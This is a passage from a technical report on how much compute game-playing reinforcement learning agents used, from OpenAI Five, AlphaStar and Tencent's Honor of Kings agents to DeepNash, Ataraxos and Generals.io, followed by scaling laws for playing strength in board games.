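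The game servers and the optimisers ran without waiting for each other. In a small comparison, a run that made them wait learned roughly as much from each version but took nearly three times as long to reach a rating of 150.

At its largest, the system used 1,536 GPUs as optimisers. Each processed 120 sequences of 16 steps per update, for a total of 2.9 million steps. Batches ranged from about 1 to 3 million steps over the run. Up to 1,440 more GPUs chose moves, and up to 172,800 processors ran the games. Training took 180 days, spread over ten months because of restarts and returns to earlier versions. OpenAI put the total at about 45,000 years of play.

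This much play accounts for most of the reported 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP. At 7.5 steps a second, 45,000 years of play is about 10^13 steps for each of the five heroes. By the rule used earlier for DQN, training on one step takes about six operations per parameter. Five heroes × 10^13 steps × 6 × 159 million parameters gives about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, three quarters of the reported total.

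The reported figure is for the day of the match against the world champions. It had risen to 820 ± 50 when OpenAI stopped the run nine days later. It excludes the computing for practice games and all the work on earlier agents that the team discarded. Berner and colleagues advise taking the number "with a large grain of salt".

### What a larger batch bought

An update based on few steps is noisy, because the steps happen to come from particular games. Averaging over more of them gives a better direction, but once the noise is small, additional data hardly helps. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described the trade-off with a formula that amounts to

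updates needed = minimum number × (1 + B* / B)

where B is the batch size and B* a critical size that depends on the task. When B is much smaller than B*, doubling the batch almost halves the number of updates, so training takes half the time and about the same total compute. When B is much larger, doubling it saves hardly any time and doubles the compute. At B = B*, training takes twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum amount of data.

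One can estimate B* without trying many batch sizes by dividing the variance of the changes computed from individual examples by the squared size of the average change. McCandlish and colleagues found that this ratio, the gradient noise scale, predicted the critical batch size to within about a factor of ten across tasks ranging from recognising digits to playing Atari games. For full Dota 2, the ratio was at least 10 million. It was impractical for them to check that figure with complete training runs, but it suggested that OpenAI Five's batches were still small enough that doubling the number of machines would halve the training time.

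The results of Berner and colleagues fell short of this. They trained agents for about a week each with batches from 61,000 to 1,966,000 steps. With a batch of 983,000 steps, eight times the baseline, an agent reached a rating of 175 about 2.5 times as fast as with the baseline batch. Since each update used eight times as much data, reaching that rating took 8 / 2.5 = 3.2 times the compute. In the formula, a speed-up of 2.5 corresponds to a critical batch of only about 270,000 steps.

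The shortfall may be smaller in a full run. McCandlish and colleagues found that the critical batch size typically grows by a factor of ten or more during training, and a rating of 175 is early for an agent that ended at 254. The formula also assumes the best learning rate for each batch size, but Berner and colleagues used one rate for all sizes to save compute. Going by the early figures, a run that took two months with the large batch would have taken five months with the small one. So some of OpenAI Five's compute probably made training finish sooner, which mattered with a match date approaching, without making the agent stronger.

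### Why old experience was nearly useless

More machines also helped less if the data they supplied was out of date. Early in the project, the game servers sent a game to the optimisers only when it was over. By then the start of the game was hours old and the network had changed thousands of times, so the corrections were often useless or harmful. The researchers measured this delay as staleness, the number of published versions between the network that played a step and the network that learned from it. In their small runs, a staleness of about eight, or only a few minutes, slowed learning markedly. The final system aimed for a staleness between zero and one.

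Reusing data also hurt training. When the optimisers used each step two or three times on average, training took up to twice as long to reach the same rating. At the highest level tested, a little over six times, the agent appeared to settle below a rating of 75, worse than the hand-written program. The researchers increased reuse by running fewer games, which also made the data less varied, and that may explain part of the harm. Even at an average of one use per step, random sampling picks some steps twice and others never. The best run made such repeats rarer by producing almost twice as much data as the optimisers could use.

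DQN, by comparison, stored a million frames and reused them freely. Q-learning can do this because it estimates an action's value assuming the best play afterwards, regardless of which policy chose the action. PPO evaluates an action by what followed under the policy at the time, so its data becomes outdated as the policy changes. One optimiser's buffer held about 65,000 steps, less than two and a half hours of play, and the system discarded its 45,000 years of play almost as soon as it had used them. Berner and colleagues concluded that data quality mattered even more than compute, at least early in training.

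### Looking minutes ahead

In the grid world, γ made distant rewards count for less than near ones. Berner and colleagues convert it into a length of game time, the horizon:

H = T / (1 − γ)

where T is the duration of one step, 0.133 seconds. The grid world's γ of 0.9 would give OpenAI Five a horizon of 1.3 seconds. For a horizon of 180 seconds, γ has to be about 0.9993, and a reward three minutes away then counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

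Many researchers had doubted that ordinary methods could learn over such long periods, because the effect of a single action is hard to distinguish from the effects of thousands of others. They expected to need hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one part of the program sets goals for another. The team took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with horizons from 45 to 720 seconds. Agents with longer horizons beat the original more often, though the gains became smaller at the top of the range. Lengthening the horizon by changing γ adds no computation to an update, so these gains did not come from a larger computer. They depended on starting with an agent that was already good, and the team did not try the longest horizons from the start of training.

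A long horizon in training does not prove that an agent plans ahead. To look for plans, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained an additional model to predict what the agent would do from the LSTM's stored values. They found signs of some subgoals minutes before the agent carried them out. Berner and colleagues describe a case from the first game against the world champions. As two of OpenAI Five's heroes attacked a tower, the predicted chance that they would help destroy it rose, then fell back to zero when human players chased them away. Creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later. The stored values evidently contained information about coming events, but it is harder to tell whether they amount to a plan or to a good forecast of the agent's own habits.

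In June 2018, Irpan was most surprised that PPO worked in such long games. He had credited hardware and software about equally for progress in AI, but now leaned towards 60–40 in favour of hardware.

### Losing in August and winning in April

Irpan also gave OpenAI Five about an even chance of beating a professional team that August at The International, the game's annual world championship. It lost both games there. OpenAI said in *The International 2018 Results* that the agent needed more training, bug fixes and the removal of its remaining hand-written rules. OpenAI Five then won every recorded match against professionals.

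| Date | Opponent | Games won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| August 2018 | Two teams at The International | 0–2 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

OpenAI attributed the turnaround to eight times more training compute, and reported that the April version won 99.9% of games against the one from The International. It wrote that it had expected to need sophisticated new algorithms, but that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". The team also changed the network. Three days after the second loss at The International, it doubled the size of the LSTM, which raised the number of parameters from 44 million to 157 million. Over the following months, it added observations and let the network make some decisions that fixed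 rules had made before, though some hand-written rules remained to the end.

Two games against one team could not show whether OpenAI Five had weaknesses that others might find. From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against it online. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. The wins include 3,140 games that human teams abandoned, some right after choosing heroes. Without those, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or about 99.0%. The true rate probably lies between the two, since people mostly leave games they are losing.

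OpenAI Five's 42 losses were to 29 teams, one of which won ten games. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that only three other teams won three games in a row. According to ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2*, the team with ten wins used split-pushing throughout, which means attacking buildings in several lanes at once instead of meeting the enemy in one big fight. OpenAI Five relied heavily on big group fights, so split-pushing may have exploited a real weakness. The 3,193 teams played little more than two games each on average, so few had the chance to look for it.

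### Changing the network without starting again

During these ten months, the game's publisher, Valve, released new versions of the game, and the team kept adding observations and actions. When such changes alter a network's inputs or outputs, researchers normally train a new network from scratch. The OpenAI team instead modified the trained network so that it could continue at the same level of skill, a procedure they called surgery.

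The simplest case is a new observation. Suppose part of the network calculates 0.5a + 0.2b from two inputs, and the researchers add a third, c. If they give c a weight of zero, its value doesn't affect the result, and the agent plays exactly as before. Further training can then move the weight away from zero if c proves useful. For additional units inside the network, the researchers set the incoming weights at random and the outgoing weights to zero. They use random incoming weights because units that start out identical would receive identical corrections and never learn different things.

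Doubling the size of the LSTM was harder. Its stored values feed back into it at the next step, so new units with random weights would disturb the old ones, while zero weights would leave the new units identical. The team used random weights small enough not to lower the agent's rating noticeably. They introduced new actions gradually, raising the share of practice games that allowed them from none to all. When they abruptly let the agent decide whether to pay for a dead hero's immediate return, it made worse decisions than the old fixed rule, and its whole strategy began to adapt to games in which both sides made these bad decisions.

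Berner and colleagues report more than twenty surgeries, while *Neural Network Surgery with Sets* (2019) reports 18 major ones and describes a way to automatically find which parameters to carry over. One of the last game updates came eight days before the match against OG, too late to train a new agent. By a rough estimate, restarting after every major change would have lengthened the project from 10 months to 40.

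### The same skill for a fifth of the compute

After the match, the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from random parameters, using the final version of the training setup. Rerun used 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of OpenAI Five's total, and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The team stopped training at that point, although Rerun was still improving.

The paper is inconsistent about how long this took. The main text gives the length as two months but the dates as 18 May to 12 June 2019, which are 25 days apart. "June" is probably a mistake for "July", because an appendix has the run ending on 12 July, after 55 days, and the training schedule goes up to day 42.

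| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for adjusting the network | 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days by the OG match | 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days |
| GPUs adjusting the network | 480 to 1,536 | 512 |
| GPUs choosing moves | 500 to 1,440 | 512 |
| Processors running games | 80,000 to 172,800 | 51,200 |
| Steps in a batch | about 1 to 3 million | 983,040 |
| LSTM units | 2,048, later 4,096 | 4,096 |
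| Reward horizon | 60 rising to 840 seconds | 180 rising to 360 seconds |

Rerun makes it harder to attribute the improvement after The International to compute alone. If the April version used eight times as much compute as the August version, then the August version, which lost to professionals, used roughly 100 petaflop/s-days. Rerun used about 50% more than that and was stronger than the agent that beat the world champions. Most of the difference between Rerun and the August version must come from the larger network, the better observations and the settings the team had worked out in between. But the team worked these out by training OpenAI Five, so they could not have trained Rerun first.

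Surgery probably also limited OpenAI Five's skill. OpenAI Five levelled off below the strength that Rerun reached, and Berner and colleagues say they still have to learn how to continue a long run without such a loss. But the order in which OpenAI Five received new features may have protected it from a problem in Rerun, where an expensive item that falls to the ground when its owner dies started a decline in skill. In a repeat without the item, the agent kept improving. The team suspects that the item made rewards too erratic to predict reliably, and that OpenAI Five avoided the problem because it received the item only after team spirit had reached 1.

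### A smaller game than people play

OpenAI Five and its opponents played with 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and without the items that let a player control several units at once. The program followed fixed rules for which items to buy, which to keep ready for use, in what order to improve its heroes' abilities and how to move the courier, a unit that delivers items. In training, it randomly varied shopping lists based on what people usually buy. These lists were its only use of data from human games.

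The network also received its information in a more convenient form than people do. A human player has to move the view and click on units to check their condition, while OpenAI Five received all this information at every step. Rendering the screen for every practice game would have required many times more computing. Berner and colleagues do not think this difference seriously distorted the comparison with humans, since they were studying strategy and not vision, but they did not test an agent that plays from the screen.

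Restricting the heroes simplified the draft, in which the teams take turns choosing heroes before a game, as well as the fighting. With 17 heroes, there are 4,900,896 possible combinations of two teams. OpenAI Five estimated its chance of winning with every combination in advance, and a simple program then chose the hero that gave it the best estimated chance if the opponents made their strongest choices in reply. In the first game against OG, the estimate rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after the human team's first choice. With 117 heroes, there would be about 2 × 10^16 combinations, too many to evaluate this way.

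It is uncertain how much more training the full game would need. In a small test, early training with 80 heroes progressed at about 0.8 times the speed of training with 17. Berner and colleagues infer that an agent could reach a similar level with 80 heroes in about 20% more time, although a speed of 0.8 means 25% more, and they note that the slowdown could become worse later in training. In a larger effort, OpenAI trained for several weeks with up to 25 heroes. Its play with the new heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players but was improving too slowly to reach professional level before the match with OG. OpenAI suggested that the network might be too small, that the new heroes needed better-matched opponents, or that they simply needed more time. It had not investigated which explanation was right when it retired OpenAI Five.

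## Did other complex games need as much computing?

By OpenAI's figures, OpenAI Five used nearly 30 million times as much training compute as DQN. Agents for other complex games give some idea of whether it needed that much. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, probably used a similar amount to OpenAI Five. Tencent's agents for a simpler game similar to Dota 2 used much less. In the board game Stratego, the cost of training a strong program fell about 500-fold between 2022 and 2025.

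### Thirty agents playing Capture the Flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents that DeepMind trained to play capture the flag in Quake III Arena, a shooting game that players see through their character's eyes. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents received only an 84 × 84 pixel picture and the points on the scoreboard, so unlike OpenAI Five they had to recognise opponents in the image. They did not learn from human games, and every match took place on a new random map.

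An agent that received a reward only for winning learned nothing. With fixed rewards for events such as capturing a flag, agents improved but stalled below the level of strong human players. The researchers therefore trained 30 agents at once, each with its own reward values for 13 kinds of event. From time to time, the program compared two agents. If one was clearly weaker, it received a copy of the stronger one's network, rewards and settings, with a few of the copied values changed by 20%. This spread the best reward values through the group, and the agents also had varied teammates and opponents to practise with.

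These agents did better than the strong human players. In tests with 40 people who had experience of such games, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. None of the 40 was described as a professional, so this was an easier test than OpenAI Five's. Two professional games testers looked for weaknesses in the agents. On a single fixed map, they won consistently after six hours because they had worked out the agents' preferred routes. On random maps, they won only 25% of games after twelve hours of practice. The agents hit 80% of their targets against 48% for humans, but they still won more often than people did when the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to the human level.

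The agents learned from 1,920 games running at once, while OpenAI Five used up to 172,800 processors to run its games. These figures aren't enough to calculate how many operations the agents' training took, but they suggest a much smaller project than OpenAI Five.

### AlphaStar's league of opponents

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, with much of the map hidden. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that their program AlphaStar had about 10^26 possible choices at each step. They first trained it to imitate 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of human players. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players.

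Human games were important because StarCraft is hard to explore by chance. An agent that fights well with ground units will usually do worse when it first tries aircraft, and it is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of steps needed to build and use them well. AlphaStar therefore kept using human data during reinforcement learning. Training penalized it for moving away from the policy that imitated human players, and in some games gave it extra rewards for following strategies taken from human play. In a simplified test on one map, an agent without any human data reached a rating of 149, one that only imitated human play reached 936, and one that combined reinforcement learning with all these uses of human data reached 1,540.

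With plain self-play, an agent can also keep changing its strategy without becoming harder to beat, because strategy A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A. To avoid this, DeepMind trained a league of 12 agents. Three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, would play against people. Three others trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, and the remaining six looked for weaknesses in the whole league. The system regularly saved copies of all 12, which added up to almost 900 different opponents.

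The main agents played about half their games against saved opponents, which the system chose with a probability proportional to

(1 − p)^k

where p is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and k is a setting. Suppose k = 2 and the league contains three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. They have weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays 1%, 28% and 71% of these games against them. It therefore spends little time on opponents it already beats and cannot neglect a rare strategy that beats it. In the simplified test, adding the agents that look for weaknesses raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

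DeepMind trained each of the 12 agents for 44 days on 32 TPU v3 devices, Google's third generation of chips for neural networks. Nine of the agents, which used three quarters of this hardware, were there to provide better opponents. The Register (2019) calculated that renting all 384 devices would have cost about $3.2 million at the prices of the time.

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level with all three races, placing it above 99.8% of ranked players. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes it as the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport "without any game restrictions", though it played on only four of the seven maps then in use. It had a limited camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, which made the comparison with people fairer. It used anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study it. AlphaStar played a more complete game than OpenAI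 Five but did not show that it could beat the world's best players.

### Forty heroes in Honor of Kings

Honor of Kings, a mobile game from the Chinese company Tencent, is closer to Dota 2, with the same team size and goal. In *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ye and colleagues (2020) set out to train agents for 40 heroes, compared with 17 for OpenAI Five. This raises the number of possible combinations of two teams from 4.9 million to 214 billion.

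When they copied OpenAI's approach of mixing the heroes at random, the agent was still 400 Elo points below their target after 480 hours. They had more success by starting with easier versions of the task:

1. They divided the heroes into four groups of ten and trained a separate small network on each group, always with the same two teams. This took 144 hours.
2. A single larger network then played in the same games and learned to reproduce the four networks' move probabilities and value estimates. This took 48 hours.
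3. Finally, that network practised with random teams from all 40 heroes for another 144 hours.

Training Tencent's agents took 14 days in total on 320 GPUs and 35,000 ordinary processors. OpenAI Five took 180 days and at least three times as many GPUs. Tencent's agents learned through self-play, and the researchers used human games only to find evenly matched teams for the first stage.

The agents won 40 of 42 matches against professional teams over ten weeks. They then won 97.7% of 642,047 public matches, in which only top-ranked players could take part, as often as they liked. This is stronger evidence that people could not easily find a winning strategy than OpenAI Five's 7,257 public games. The matches still left out 61 of the game's 101 heroes at the time, but had no other restrictions on the rules once they began.

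Better training does not explain all of the difference in hardware. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) notes that Honor of Kings has a smaller map than Dota 2, fewer abilities per hero and usually shorter games. Ye and colleagues could also build on OpenAI Five, and used a variant of PPO, an LSTM and one network for all heroes. The amount of hardware is also a poor measure of a game's difficulty. According to *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Tencent's earlier system for one-on-one matches ran on 1,064 GPUs, over three times as many as the later system, although that total may have covered several heroes at once.

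### Stratego, where the cost fell

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10 × 10 board and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it fights, and there are more than 10^33 possible arrangements. A player who always bluffs in the same situation soon gives the bluff away, so good play has to be partly random.

This causes trouble for ordinary self-play. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. If the first player shows heads more often, the second learns to show tails, the first then switches to tails, and the cycle continues. The stable solution is for both to choose each side half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing their own.

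In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) dealt with this by changing the reward. Their program, DeepNash, lost reward when it chose an action more often than a reference policy did, and gained reward when its opponent did so. This makes learning converge instead of cycling. The resulting policy becomes the new reference, and in theory repeating the process leads to a Nash equilibrium of the original game. DeepNash used no human games and did not search during play, because existing search methods could not handle so many hidden arrangements. It trained on about 5.5 billion games, using 1,024 TPU nodes.

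DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon, which put it in third place. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that this result overstated its strength, because most top players had already left the site. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. It lost most of its games against the highest-ranked players it met.

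Sokota and colleagues then built Ataraxos, which beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Training Ataraxos took one week on 16 H100 GPUs, plus four days on four of them for an additional network, and cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices, but this relies on its corresponding author's memory that training took two to three months. The two programs have never played each other because, according to DeepMind, DeepNash's code no longer works.

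### What made the second program cheaper

Newer chips account for only part of the saving. The estimate for DeepNash works out to about $2 an hour for each TPU, which was rated at 123 trillion operations a second. An H100 cost at most $2.60 an hour and was rated at about 990 trillion, so a dollar bought roughly six times as many operations. If both programs used the same share of their chips' rated speed, Ataraxos needed 60 to 90 times fewer operations than DeepNash.

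It also needed less experience. Ataraxos learned from about 160 million games and 50 billion training examples, against 5.5 billion games and 5 to 10 trillion examples for DeepNash. Since the number of examples fell at least as much as the number of operations, most of the saving in operations came from learning more from each example. Several changes contributed to this:

- DeepNash kept its learning rate and the strength of its penalty constant. Ataraxos started with large changes to the network and a strong penalty for straying from random play, then reduced both during training. The penalty prevented circling early on, when the changes were large, and later left the program free to refine its play.
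- Ataraxos trained only on moves that turned out much better or worse than expected, which were about a quarter of all the moves it played. This made each round of training about 2.5 times faster. It also made the program stronger for the same number of games, which the researchers cannot yet explain.
- A new simulator ran the games on the GPUs themselves, at up to about 10 million moves a second. Instead of storing every observation, it reconstructed old positions from the history of the game when the network needed them, which saved memory.

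Ataraxos also searched during play. Another network guessed the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program played out candidate moves from 1,000 of these guesses. This took about 1.26 seconds a move on one H100 and raised its rating from 2,095 to 2,218. The 123-point gain corresponds to an expected score of about 0.67 against the program without search, so most of its strength came from training.

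The researchers tested Ataraxos with individual parts removed, but these tests do not show how much each part contributed to the saving over DeepNash. More compute still helped, since when they trained Ataraxos without spreading the work over several GPUs, it ended with a substantially lower rating. The $8,000 covers only the final run, not the experiments that led to it.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in seven days on four GPUs to play Generals.io, a real-time online strategy game on a grid with hidden information. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The researchers trained it only on the most informative moves, which halved the computing needed for each round, and wrote a simulator that runs more than 40 million frames a second on one GPU.

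Both projects could do this because the rules of their games are short enough to rewrite for a GPU. Rewriting Dota 2, whose code is far longer, would be much harder. The fall in cost for Stratego therefore does not mean someone could now train OpenAI Five for a few thousand dollars.

### Did the largest runs end in 2019?

Only some developers report the number of operations. For the others, the table uses OpenAI's method of estimating the number from hardware and training time, assuming the chips ran at a third of their rated speed.

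| Agent | Year | Training compute in petaflop/s-days | Source of the estimate | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2013 | 0.000027 | OpenAI's count of operations | a factor of two or three |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | about 1,700 | OpenAI's comparison with AlexNet | a factor of two or three |
| OpenAI Five | 2019 | 770 ± 50 | Berner and colleagues | leaves out the practice games |
| Rerun | 2019 | 150 ± 5 | Berner and colleagues | leaves out the practice games |
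| AlphaStar | 2019 | about 2,800 | hardware reported by Vinyals and colleagues | actual use of the chips; half of them only chose moves |
| Honor of Kings, 40 heroes | 2020 | about 20 to 190 | hardware reported by Ye and colleagues | assumes GPUs between a P40 and a V100, the types in Tencent's earlier system |
| DeepNash | 2022 | about 2,500 to 3,800 | hardware and duration reported by Sokota and colleagues | duration from memory; assumes one chip per node |
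| Ataraxos | 2025 | about 40 | hardware reported by Sokota and colleagues | actual use of the chips |
| Generals.io agent | 2026 | about 9 | hardware reported by Straka and colleagues | assumes H100 GPUs |

The figures for OpenAI Five and AlphaStar count different work. OpenAI counted only the computing that adjusted its agent's network, and half of AlphaStar's chips did this work. Counting only those chips gives about 1,400 petaflop/s-days for AlphaStar, against 770 for OpenAI Five. AlphaStar's true figure could be much lower. Its 12 agents each learned from about 50,000 steps a second for 44 days, which at six operations per weight for each step comes to only about 22 petaflop/s-days. That estimate is too low, because the network applies many of its weights repeatedly, to different units and parts of the map, but the two estimates for AlphaStar are so far apart that it is unclear which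 agent used more computing.

The comparison between AlphaStar and DeepNash is safer because both used TPU v3 chips. AlphaStar ran on 384 devices with four chips each, so it used about 68,000 chip-days. DeepNash used between 61,000 and 92,000 chip-days if each of its nodes was a single chip, and four times as many if each was a four-chip device like AlphaStar's. At least one run in 2022 was therefore about as large as the largest of 2019, and it probably used more compute than OpenAI Five.

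Even so, the rapid growth in compute for specialist agents, those trained for a single game, seems to have ended around 2017. Training compute rose about 60-million-fold in the four years from DQN to AlphaGo Zero. Over the next five years, the compute used in the largest runs in the table little more than doubled, a change within the error of the estimates. This may be because a laboratory has little to gain from a larger run once its agent beats the best human players.

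As a result, these games provide almost no direct evidence of what a specialist agent would gain from, say, 100 times DeepNash's compute. They do show that an agent can become much stronger without a larger run, since Ataraxos beat a world champion using about a hundredth as much compute as a program that had lost to most of the top players it faced.

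## How predictably does playing strength rise with compute?

Agents built years apart differ in their methods as well as their compute, so the historical record cannot easily show what compute alone contributes. Researchers can separate the two by keeping the game and the learning method fixed, training many agents with different amounts of compute, and fitting a formula to the results. Such a formula is a scaling law. Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, reviewed more than 50 studies, mostly of language models, and found that the usual form is a power law. For playing strength it looks like this:

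strength = a × C^α

Here C is the training compute, and a and α are numbers fitted to the data. If α is 0.5, for example, four times the compute doubles an agent's strength. The formula is a straight line on logarithmic scales, so researchers can fit it to small training runs and extend it to predict the result of a large one. The line may not continue beyond the fitted runs, and Sengupta and colleagues warn that these laws do not always hold for other kinds of network or training methods.

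### Why a game's own score is a poor yardstick

In Starpilot, a simple shooting game, the agent gets 1 point for every enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, point out that an agent needs some ability to aim and dodge to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. The unevenness of a graph of score against compute is therefore partly due to how the designers chose to award points. If they had awarded 50 points for finishing a level, the same agents playing the same way would have produced a different curve.

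Elo ratings avoid this problem in two-player games because they depend only on who wins. A player's Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of its strength, and its expected score is its strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) uses this to show that if ratings rise by c points for every tenfold increase in compute, strength rises as compute to the power c/400. For example, a slope of 200 points gives an exponent of 0.5, so ten times the compute multiplies strength by about 3.16, and the stronger agent's expected score against the weaker one is 3.16 / 4.16 = 0.76.

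### Hex on boards of seven sizes

Andy Jones chose Hex for *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* because a larger board makes the game harder without changing its rules. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots from different stages of training and had each one play 1,024 games against every other on its board. To anchor the snapshots' ratings, Jones set the rating of MoHex, a program that can play Hex perfectly on boards of up to 9 × 9, to zero.

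For each amount of compute, Jones took the best rating that any agent had reached. On every board, these best ratings stay flat at the level of random play, then climb steadily, and level off at perfect play. A single formula describes the climb on all seven boards:

Elo = 510 × log10(C) − 430 × board width − 4,400

Setting the rating to zero gives the compute needed for perfect play, about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP on the smallest board and 1.6 × 10^16 on the largest. Each additional row and column multiplies it by 10^(430/510), or about seven, so the six steps from the smallest board to the largest multiply it by about 100,000. Formulas fitted only to the smaller boards also predicted the results on larger ones, and the error shrank quickly as Jones added board sizes to the fit. Jones had wondered whether strength would jump when an agent discovered some key idea, but found no such jumps, perhaps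 because the rules of Hex are so simple.

Jones summarises the slope by saying that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time. The same would be true of a simple game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. The agreement is only approximate, though. Neumann and Gros note that two thirds corresponds to an exponent of 1, or 400 points for ten times the compute. The fitted slope is 510 points, which gives a win rate of about 71%.

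Jones also varied how many positions the agents examined before each move. On the 9 × 9 board, ten times more training compute made up for about 15 times less compute during play. An agent that needed to examine 60 positions to reach a certain rating could reach it with four after ten times as much training. This trade is no longer possible once the agent examines only one position. For a fixed network, more search helps less and less as play approaches the network's limit, but the curve is regular enough that *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* fit one part of it and accurately predicted the rest.

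### Connect Four, Pentago and two games where bigger was worse

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents for Connect Four and for Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after every move. They varied the width of the network from 4 to 256 neurons and repeated each run six times, which gave them 1,326 agents for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago. A player has at most 7 possible moves in Connect Four and up to 288 in Pentago, yet the two games had almost the same scaling laws:

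- With ample compute, strength rose as the number of network parameters to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago.
- With the best network size for each budget, strength rose as compute to the power 0.55 in both games. Ten times the compute therefore adds 220 Elo points and gives an expected score of 0.78 against the weaker agent.

Together these laws determine how large the network should be. If strength grows as size^0.88 and as compute^0.55, the best size grows as compute^(0.55/0.88), or about compute^0.62. With ten times the compute, the network should be about four times as large. By this rule, DeepMind's networks for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to 100 times too small for the compute spent on training them. Neumann and Gros are tentative about this conclusion, because Go and chess are much larger games and DeepMind used another type of network. A smaller network also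 needs less compute per position during play.

In Connect Four the trend continued until the agents were within ten points of a perfect player. These laws cannot hold beyond perfect play, because extending the straight line further would predict ratings that no player can reach.

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that ratings in checkers and Oware, an African seed-capturing game, rose with network size up to a point, after which larger networks played worse. Oware agents trained with other settings reached higher ratings, so the networks had not reached perfect play.

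Neumann and Gros propose an explanation based on how often each position occurs in training. If players choose at random among seven moves, each of the seven positions after the first move occurs in one game in seven, and each of the 49 positions after the second in one game in 49. The hundredth most common position is therefore roughly a hundredth as common as the first, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Neumann and Gros found roughly the same pattern in the games of trained agents. Their networks predicted the outcome best for the most common positions, and larger networks also did well on rarer ones. This could explain why strength rises so smoothly, because each increase in size lets the network handle more of the rarer positions. The theory was first proposed for language models, and nobody has yet derived the Elo laws from it.

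In Connect Four the board fills up, and there are so many possible full boards that each one is rare. Checkers and Oware remove pieces, and many games therefore reach one of a small set of nearly empty boards, which appear in training as often as the openings. In Oware, the larger networks evaluated these endings more accurately than the smaller ones did, but the openings less accurately. That hurts their play, because search can work out an almost empty board without much help from the network. During training, the largest network's error on openings fell and then rose again, while its error on endings kept falling.

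Neumann and Gros suspect that the network forgets openings because their value changes as the players improve, while the outcome of an endgame stays mostly the same. Leaving late positions out of the training data did not solve the problem, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

### Using compute itself as the measure of skill

Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI wanted scaling laws for single-player games, where an agent has no opponent to be rated against. Their measure, intrinsic performance, is the least compute with which any network of the same family reaches a given score. If an agent averages 15 points in Starpilot, and the most efficient training run to reach 15 points used 10^15 FLOP, the agent's intrinsic performance is 10^15, even if its own training used ten times as much compute.

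This removes the unevenness of the score, but it also means that the best runs lie on a straight line by definition. Intrinsic performance cannot tell a researcher what score a larger run will reach. It can help decide how to divide a budget between a larger network and more practice. The fitted law has the form

I^(−β) = (N₀ / N)^p + (E₀ / E)^q

where I is intrinsic performance, N the number of parameters, E the number of steps of experience, and the other letters stand for fitted constants. Each term on the right measures a shortage. When the network is very large, the first term almost vanishes, and only more experience can improve the agent much.

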